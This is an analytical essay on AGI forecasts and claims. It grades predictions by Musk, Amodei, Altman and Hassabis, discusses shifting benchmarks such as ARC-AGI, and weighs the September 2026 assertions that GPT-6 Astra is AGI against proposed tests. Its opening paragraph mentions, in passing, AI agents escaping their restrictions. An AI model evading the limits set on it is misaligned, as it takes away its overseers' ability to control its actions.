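In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he thinks many people who still doubt AI are being evasive. He says that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on what should alarm them, such as AI agents escaping their restrictions or AI solving a Millennium problem. Now that both have happened, he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics deny that they ever doubted the latest achievement and name another that would really count. His test is to imagine sending the past few weeks' news back to 2006 and to ask whether people then would have seen the beginning of a transformation.

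Aaronson is right that people should have to admit when an event they called impossible has happened. But a weakness of his test is that people in 2006 would have been astonished partly because they wrongly assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could do almost everything else too. Someone who now thinks that proving famous theorems is a poor sign of AGI may therefore have learned from the evidence, although they may also be avoiding it.

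One way to judge whether a test was revised fairly is to check whether its fault existed before anybody passed it. ARC Prize's replacement of ARC-AGI-1 is an example of a fair revision. In its announcement of the 2024 results, the organisation admitted that a large share of the puzzles could be solved by methods with little bearing on general intelligence, and said that a new version would follow. Its news archive dates these results to 6 December 2024, two weeks before o3's record score. In a comment that Willison quotes, Chollet wrote that passing the old test shows a system has some ability to deal with the unfamiliar, but very little about how much.

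Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has allowed an outside force since 2000, and the AI proof relies on one. Scientific American predicted that some mathematicians would call this a loophole. Mathematicians can fairly say that the version without a force is more interesting, but anyone who accepted Clay's problem as the test and now says that AI has not passed it is evading the result by changing the rules.

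Some positions cannot be proven wrong. In a 2014 book, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote that if machines take over much of today's research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation'", according to Understanding AI. This is a reasonable prediction of how mathematicians will keep busy, but no machine could meet it as a standard for doing mathematics, because any research that machines took over would no longer count as mathematics.

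Sceptics are also right to reject false claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that were already in print. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (2025) reports that LeCun mocked the company, and he was right to. Seven months later an OpenAI model did disprove one of Erdős's conjectures, and the earlier false claim was no reason to doubt this result.

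Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas. The earlier versions measured a gap between AI and ordinary people, who could solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model's failure on the new tasks will reveal another such gap if ordinary people can do them. But if only exceptional people can, failure won't be evidence that AI falls short of general human intelligence, because most people would fail too.

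## What company leaders say, and the claim that AGI has arrived

The people who run AI companies can try new models months before outsiders can. They also raise money and sell products on the promise of future advances. Their forecasts have been among the earliest, and the dates for some of them have now arrived.

### What the leaders have forecast

| Who, and when | What he expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
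| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | 2026 at the earliest |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" | 2025 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI with all the mental abilities of a human | 2030 to 2035 |
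| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2026, or 2027 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | As in 2025 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | As in 2025 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis has changed his forecast in both directions. In May 2023 he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). He later settled on five to ten years. According to 程 (2026), in the Chinese news report *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he kept to that for a long time, then cut it to three to five years at the start of 2026. Kanchwala notes that other outlets quote longer forecasts from him in early 2026, so it is unclear exactly how his forecast changed. Another Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), quotes him as saying in June that AGI was three to five years away, give or take a year.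 In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* it was two to three years away.

Between June and October, the early end of his range moved eight months earlier, from June 2029 to October 2028, and the late end moved 20 months earlier, from June 2031 to October 2029. He has therefore mainly become more confident that AGI won't take long.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is unusually high. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which, as Kanchwala describes it, would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. 程 describes a version in which the training data stops at 1901 and the system must come up with what Einstein published in 1905. Nearly every physicist of the time would have failed, whereas LEAP's test requires only that AI beat a 90th-percentile professional. If Hassabis wants his forecast judged by the Einstein Test,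 it is one of the boldest on record.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, he forecast that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all tasks in two to three years, which means January 2027 at the earliest.

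Altman has been less consistent about what AGI means. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". *‘It’s missing something’* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025) reports that in August he presented GPT-5 as a significant step towards AGI but not its arrival. TechSpot (2026) reports that he had also predicted AGI by 2030.

Musk's definition is the simplest and the most demanding, because an AI smarter than any single person would have to beat the best specialist in every field. He has pushed his forecast back by one to two years in less than two years, so in his latest forecast such an AI is about as far off as it was in 2024.

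### Three predictions that have come due

By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the prominent predictions it grades, and counted four as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Three of the missed predictions were by Musk, Amodei and Altman.

In March 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. That is now more than eleven months overdue. Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026, and none met its staff standard on even one task, so AI is still well short of matching the best person at everything.

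**Amodei: AI writing 90% of code.** In March 2025 Amodei said this would happen within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. How far he missed depends on whose code counts. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, which would make it about a month late. For software as a whole it is at least a year late and probably still false. Census Bureau figures put the share of US computing and publishing firms that use AI at somewhat above 60%, and many of those still write much of their code by hand. (Large firms write more code than small ones, so the share of firms is only a rough guide.)

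Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did start using agents that year, mainly for programming, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a client's standard. The prediction about output arguably came true at AI companies about six months late, in the first half of 2026, given the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. It has not yet come true across the economy, since the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit has not risen.

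The website's score of one correct prediction in five is not a fair measure of anyone's accuracy, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims. Its grading can also be harsh. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which led him to say that hospitals should stop training them. The website counts this as wrong because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. The increase shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but AI could read scans better than radiologists without reducing their number, because radiologists also do other work.

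All three company leaders were too optimistic, but their errors were much smaller than those of AI researchers, who were too pessimistic about mathematics. Todd likewise found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. Amodei's and Altman's predictions came closest to being right inside AI companies. A leader who sees what a new model can do on his engineers' work may judge its abilities correctly but badly misjudge how soon a bank or hospital will use it.

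### Inside knowledge or salesmanship?

80,000 Hours says company leaders know the technology best and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But people who doubt that AGI is near seldom start companies to build it, and those who start them have a reason to sound optimistic because they need to raise money. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than the leaders say, but perhaps only by a few years.

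A leader's forecast should change a reader's mind less if the leader would probably have said the same thing anyway. The odds formula from the section on forecasting panels can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a chief executive who is about to raise money has a 90% chance of saying "two to three years" if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it is far off. The ratio is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, so a reader who started at 50–50 moves only to 53–47. Now suppose another leader has long said "five to ten years" and has a 30% chance of switching to "two to three" if AGI is near but only a 10% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so the same reader moves to 75–25. A change of mind can therefore be more informative than a familiar claim.

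Hassabis's change looks more like the second case, because Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its own profits. But he also has outside investors to consider, because he runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that split off from DeepMind in 2021. 澎湃新闻 reports that it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. In 2026, forecasters with no AI company to promote also moved their dates earlier, which suggests he was responding to real progress. Their shift also means his new forecast adds less to what outsiders had already worked out.

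A reader can look for several other signs:

- **Statements against the speaker's interest.** Altman said in August 2025 that GPT-5 lacked something important, while he was trying to sell it. An admission like that deserves more weight than praise for the same product.
- **Agreement between people with different motives.** METR, which does not sell AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. This supports what Anthropic's leaders say about the speed of progress, though not any particular date for AGI.
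- **Accuracy over the next few months.** A leader who has already used the next model should be good at predicting what it will do. If a leader's forecasts are no better at six months than at three years, inside knowledge isn't helping much.
- **What the company does.** A company that expected AI to replace most of its researchers within two years would probably avoid ten-year hiring plans and long office leases. Spending on computers is weaker evidence, because customers would pay for plenty of computing even without AGI.

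The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports two reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 6 September 2026. Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived and promised 400,000 more chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang has a large financial interest in AGI because Nvidia sells the chips, but he knew far less about the model than Pachocki did, since other companies build the leading models. Pachocki's statement doesn't mean that Astra was AGI, but it is better evidence than Huang's that people inside OpenAI took the model's abilities seriously.

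### "AGI has arrived"

Huang wrote on the social network X that AGI had arrived, and congratulated OpenAI. His only argument was the line he wrote before that, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years", which is quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*.

Huang had used definitions of AGI before. In March 2024 he told an audience at Stanford that AI would pass any test people take within five years. In March 2026 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI was already here, and defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that his September post did not mention this standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until somebody sees it happen. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*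 (2026), a Chinese analysis, describes the nearest real example, a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. At the press briefing for Astra on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't happened that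 way.

Brockman declared AGI too soon by the standard he had set five months earlier, in April. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him then as expecting AGI "within the next couple years". He said it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. OpenAI's own results for Astra fall short of this. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

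Declaring AGI also carries less legal risk for OpenAI than it once did. Its agreement with Microsoft used to tie some of the two companies' rights to the arrival of AGI, so an announcement could have started a legal fight. According to 虎嗅网, the companies have replaced that clause with a fixed term. When a reporter asked Brockman if he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for OpenAI's mission. 虎嗅网 also found that three OpenAI executives had given different answers about progress: AGI by the end of the year, 80% of the way there, and already here in spirit.

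Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests checking interest rates for signs of AGI. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Halperin told Roytburg that real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and that Astra's release hardly moved them. He also cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields usually fell slightly around major AI releases.

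Real interest rates are a useful check because bond traders lose money when they are wrong, and most have no AI product to sell. But rates show whether traders expect rapid growth, not whether they expect AGI. LEAP's experts expected growth of only 5% a year in 2050 even if AI had matched the best people by 2030. If they are right, AGI could arrive without pushing real rates anywhere near the 10% that Halperin associates with the leaders' most ambitious growth forecasts.

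### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* on 10 September 2026. The assessment notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and compares Astra with those that researchers have proposed since Turing. The table lists some of these tests, with some later results added.

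| Test | What it requires | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that the designers cannot explain from the design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| Time horizon | Completing long software tasks | About a working week, at METR's usual 50% success rate |
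| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs that people are paid to do | 65% of requirements met on Epoch AI's office tasks |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Would need a robot |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | At least eight of ten difficult tasks | Some tasks close to completion, others far off |

The society accepts that Astra's results are evidence about several parts of general intelligence, but notes that nobody has tested the model directly on the other parts. It also warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. For example, Astra only wrote and checked the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is stronger evidence about OpenAI's progress than about whether Astra is AGI.

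Astra does best on tests that software can score and worse on paid work. No system without a body can pass the coffee test. That test doesn't matter to someone who counts only mental tasks, but the employment test is close to what most people mean by AGI, and Astra has not passed it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society's news service that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

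Sceptics can also set the standard too high. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Gary Marcus for this. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", then relied on the list from his bet with Brundage, parts of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. The criticism is fair, because Roytburg says the list is meant to make a "well-educated adult" concrete, but few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

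Marcus had a better test available, from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper he co-wrote. GPT-5 scored 57% on it. The test adapts ones that psychologists use on people and scores each ability separately, so a critic could point to exactly what a model lacks. If Huang or Brockman had published Astra's score on it, others could have checked their claim.

### Academics who think AGI already exists

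Some researchers who don't sell chips also think that AGI is here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas first argued that early language models were already AGI in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, but the argument applied equally to its rivals' models.

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego made a fuller case in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that people set standards for machines that no human meets. A person can be generally intelligent without being perfect, knowing every subject or being the best at anything. The four argued that we should judge language models as we judge strangers, by what they say and do across many subjects, and that current models pass.

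The philosopher Edward Feser replied that AI does not have human-level intelligence. Briggs agrees with Feser in a blog post, *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, and summarises Feser's objection as being that the academics' definition of intelligence is inadequate. This is a dispute about what intelligence is, so a higher score on another benchmark would not settle it. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires a kind of understanding that behaviour can't reveal will reject every test in the table above.

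Ben Goertzel gave Musser a more practical objection. He had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is strange, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would be AGI by most definitions. The second is more serious and resembles Hassabis's reason for proposing the Einstein Test.

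Chen and his colleagues are right that critics often demand more of machines than of people. But their own standard makes the term "AGI" less useful for forecasting. Four months before they declared that AI had reached human level, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had failed 97.5% of its projects. If AGI had already arrived by then, most of what people want to know about its effects is still unknown, including when AI will be able to do most jobs.

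### Why "AGI 2027" cannot be scored

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Whoever grades it will have to supply the definition, and the choice will decide the result:

- By Huang's standard, AGI arrived in 2026, so the prediction is already wrong or, if "2027" means "by 2027", already right.
- If AGI means an automated coder, the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts suggest that the prediction has a good chance of coming true.
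- If it means LEAP's test, most of the panel's experts would expect it to fail.
- If it means HLMI, machines would also have to do every physical task better and more cheaply than people by the end of next year.

Adding a probability wouldn't help. For a 70% forecast, the squared-error penalty would be (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the grader decided that AGI had arrived and 0.7² = 0.49 if not. Two graders who agreed on every fact about AI in 2027 could still give scores more than five times apart, so the score would mostly depend on the grader's definition of AGI.

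The same problem affects Huang's announcement and most of Altman's statements. Musk's forecast was badly wrong, but he said what he meant by AI smarter than any person, so people could tell that it had failed. "AGI 2027" would be just as easy to check if it came with one more sentence, such as a prediction that by 31 December 2027 most of LEAP's panel will agree that a system on sale meets the panel's definition. LEAP's experts put the chance of that happening by 2039 at only about 20%, so someone who expects AGI in 2027 could use this test to show that they were wrong.
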